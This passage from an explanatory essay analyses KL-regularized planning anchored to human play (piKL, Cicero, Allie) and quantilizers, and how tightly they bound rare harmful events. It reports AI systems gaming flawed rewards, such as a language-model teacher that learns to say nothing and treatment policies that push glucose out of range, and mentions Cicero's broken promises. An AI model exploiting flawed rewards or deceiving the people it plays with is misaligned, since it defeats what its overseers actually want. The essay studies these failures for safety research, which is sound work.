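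In regularized search, a single number, λ, sets the corresponding limit. The program's value estimates rank the moves explicitly, so no probe is needed to tell whether it rated another move above the one it played. Lowering λ makes the program play the higher-ranked move more often, without any retraining. How much stronger it becomes depends on how accurate those estimates are, so testing it at one value of λ can't show how well it would play at another.

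## What closeness to human play guarantees

A small KL divergence from human play limits how likely a program is to do things people almost never do, but the limit is loose. The divergence also measures distance from the anchor policy, which is only a model of how people play.

### How likely a rare event can become

Take some rare event, such as a player giving away the queen for nothing in the first five moves. Over a whole game, the event has probability p if the program follows the anchor policy and probability P if it follows its own policy against the same opponents. Let KL be the divergence between the two policies over the whole game. Sorting all possible games into those with the event and those without it can't increase the divergence, so

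KL ≥ P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side equals

P ln(1/p) + (1 − P) ln(1/(1 − p)) − H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities P and 1 − P. The middle term is never negative, and H(P) is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin. Therefore

P ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

If p is one in a million and the divergence is 1 nat, the limit is about 12%, and solving the first inequality exactly lowers it to 9.5%. A program that controls whether the event happens can reach 9.5% by playing just like the anchor in most games and steering towards the event in the rest. A divergence of 1 nat can therefore make a one-in-a-million event about 95,000 times as likely.

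Smaller increases in an event's probability require very little KL divergence from human play. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the divergence needed to raise the probability from p to a small α as approximately α ln(α/p). Raising it from one in a million to 1% takes about 0.09 nats.

### Small differences add up

The divergence over a game is the expected sum of the divergences at each of the program's moves. The table shows how this affects a one-in-a-million event over 40 moves.

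| Average KL per move (nats) | Total KL | Limit from the simple formula | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.08 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.025 | 1 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.335 | 13.4 | Over 100% | 98% |

The last row uses piKL's divergence in the opening-trap position at λ = 0.1. The first row corresponds to λ = 1, where planning raised White's expected score by only 0.004. In that example, a setting strict enough to give a useful guarantee barely improves on human play.

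Most positions offer less to gain than the trap does, so a real game at λ = 0.1 would probably add up to less than 13 nats. These limits are also worst cases. A planner makes a rare event more likely only if its value estimates favour that event, so the danger comes from rare, harmful events that the planner overrates.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats however long the task is. Over 10,000 actions, that averages about 0.0014 nats per action, which would be very hard to notice.

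### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions a person might take by their estimated value, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to how often people take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as a person to take any given action.

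In the trap position, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would castle 20% of the time, push the pawn 60% and capture with the knight 20%. This policy is 0.335 nats from the beginners' play, the same as piKL at λ = 0.1. Its expected score is slightly lower (0.570 compared with 0.594), but it only doubles the beginners' probability of capturing with the knight, while piKL quadruples it.

The two methods differ far more on very rare events. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes one choice among complete ways of playing a game. Its KL divergence from human play is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most one in 100,000. A KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would let that probability rise to about 20%.

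The factor of 1/q applies to each decision, though. A program that quantilizes every move with q = 0.5 could, in the worst case, double an event's probability each time, which over 20 moves would multiply it by more than a million. Choosing a complete policy once avoids this, but the program then has to rank whole policies, which is much harder than ranking moves. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps, with an unknown penalty in place of the unknown cost.

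Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real goal was to keep moving without falling. Programs trained to maximize the flawed scores exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But only one quantilizer, on the hopping task with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the pinball task had only 380 recorded games, which leaves 38 in the top tenth.

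Carey's quantilizers were approximations, trained to imitate the best-scoring recordings. A contributor to the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls training a real quantilizer an open problem.

### Human faults come with the anchor

These limits do little to restrict things that people do often. If something happens in 5% of human games, a divergence of 1 nat allows it in up to 56% of the AI's games.

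The value term corrects faults that lose points, such as leaving a piece undefended. It doesn't correct lies that win points, and the anchor doesn't penalize them much in situations where people often lie. Cicero's broken promises mostly involved moves that human players commonly make.

Carey's analysis shows why it helps to be selective about whom the program imitates. Suppose people's behaviour causes an average harm of k that the score leaves out. If unscored effects can only be harmful, a q-quantilizer's average unscored harm is at most k/q, so halving the harm in the data halves the limit. Cicero's developers similarly left turns that looked deceptive out of its training data, but filtering works only for faults that someone has thought to look for.

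Keeping a system close to human behavior may be enough to prevent the most extreme harms. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. Their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a system that also plans. An imitator with abilities far beyond any human's would also have to extrapolate, because there is no record of how people behave with such abilities.

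### Positions that people never reach

An imitation policy is least reliable where it has no examples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that behaviour cloning covers the situations in the demonstrations but not those that the policy's own mistakes lead to. Allie's first choice was a legal move essentially every time in human games, but in games made up of random moves, 3.4% of its first choices were illegal when its king was in check.

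Search can make this worse by leading the program to positions where the anchor and the value function are both wrong. The KL penalty may not reflect the problem, because training reduces the divergence of people from the network, while safety depends on the divergence of the program from people. Suppose people never play a certain move, but the network gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. That error adds only 0.001 nats to the training loss. If a program always plays the move, its divergence from the network is 6.9 nats, but its divergence from people is infinite.

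Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that careful imitation doesn't solve this. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions its demonstrators would never take, so it must give them some probability, which a planner can exploit. For an idealized imitator, they prove that after a simple unprecedented event, a near-optimal policy can have a small total divergence from the imitator, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way. In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. When allowed 20 nats of divergence over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies still received a neutral score. Another model preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor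 that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the demonstrators, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. They have no practical way to compute it. A LessWrong commenter on the paper replies that anyone who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too.

A more practical remedy is to collect human decisions in the positions the program reaches. *Physical AI* describes this as interactive imitation, in which an expert supervises the states the learned policy visits. This would be fairly easy in chess, because a strong player can look at any position and suggest a move. It would be harder in Diplomacy, where a sensible order depends on hours or weeks of conversation.

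### Ordinary moves, unusual plans

Suppose a plan takes ten moves, each of which people play 30% of the time. No single move looks strange, but if the choices are independent, a person would play all ten only about once in 170,000 games. The total divergence is 12 nats. At Cicero's λ of 0.003, the penalty for the whole plan is 0.036 points, about a quarter of an average player's score, but the penalty for each move is only 0.0036. A planner that looks one turn ahead counts only the penalty for a single move each time.

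The anchor may also make the plan look more normal than it is. If the people who play the first move almost never follow it with the second, an anchor based only on the current board may not reflect this.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The program earned reward for saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy stayed close to it at every decision, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize differences in the states the program reaches, as well as in its actions. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which penalizes rare states and actions much more heavily. At a χ² divergence of 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to only about one in 1,000.

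The table gives scores on the true goal, in thousands, for the diabetes task and for a traffic task that rewarded the program for high average speed. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training | Diabetes | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions reached | −48.9 | −1.25 |
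| χ² penalty on states and actions reached | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| True goal as reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in both tasks, but it allowed most of the possible improvement in the traffic task and none in the diabetes task. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that did best on the true goal, and a developer who could measure the true goal that well wouldn't need the flawed reward.

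### What games have that other settings lack

Games make most of these problems easier to detect. The rules give an exact final score, so researchers can play matches to find out whether a planner's value estimates are too optimistic. Outside games, the score is usually a stand-in for what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that a system's distance from a reference policy gives a limit on how much it can inflate its score only if one knows how large the scoring error can get at each distance. Finding that out requires a separate experiment for every scoring method.

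Game scores also have a maximum. If a win counts as 1, an exploit used in 1% of games adds at most 0.01 to the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have no maximum and their errors are occasionally enormous, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet be no more useful than the reference. The two language-model reward functions they examined didn't seem to have such errors, so the danger is theoretical for now.

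Game researchers also have a huge number of human decisions to learn from, though Allie's developers found that the supply of human games limited Allie more than its network size did. Few professions record even thousands of comparable decisions along with their results.

Errors in games do almost no harm, so Allie could safely lose to people online, and its developers could measure the gap in strength in Elo points. No comparable scale exists for doctors or managers, so it would be hard even to define working at a given person's level. Driving falls between these cases. Collisions are easy to count, and half an hour of recordings was enough for a useful anchor, but testing on real roads is dangerous.

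### Whether the methods will help people oversee stronger systems

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* suggests that skill calibration could help where imperfect people have to work with and oversee superhuman systems, and expresses hope that its techniques will be applied to that problem. The idea is reasonable, since a supervisor can more easily check a system whose steps resemble their own. But the people in the study played against Allie, and nobody tested whether they could spot or correct its errors.

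Developers use the same KL penalty when they train language models to maximize a learned reward, as Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes. Laidlaw and colleagues also give some theoretical support for penalties of this kind. Suppose the measured reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward under the reference policy, and the new policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy, measured over states and actions, is 0.5. If the measured reward then rises by more than about 0.31 standard deviations, the true reward must also have risen. But the correlation is hard to know when nobody can measure the true reward.

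The main argument against relying on a human anchor is that people want stronger systems for things they can't do themselves. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion says the plan works only until people want such things. Another points out that people can recognize a good result, such as a won chess game or a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. AlphaGo's Move 37 is a real example of such a step, and a strong human anchor would probably have suppressed it.

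*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence for building caution into the reward model instead of using a KL penalty to keep the language model close to its reference. With an ordinary reward model, language models trained with the penalty did much better than those trained without it. With a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the language model trained without the penalty did better, and it ended up far from its reference.

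Whether it is better to anchor a system to human behaviour depends largely on how well people can judge its results. An anchor mostly reduces its ability if they can judge reliably, but if a bad result can look good, resemblance to human behaviour is one of the few other things they can check. Chess can't settle the question, because anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate.
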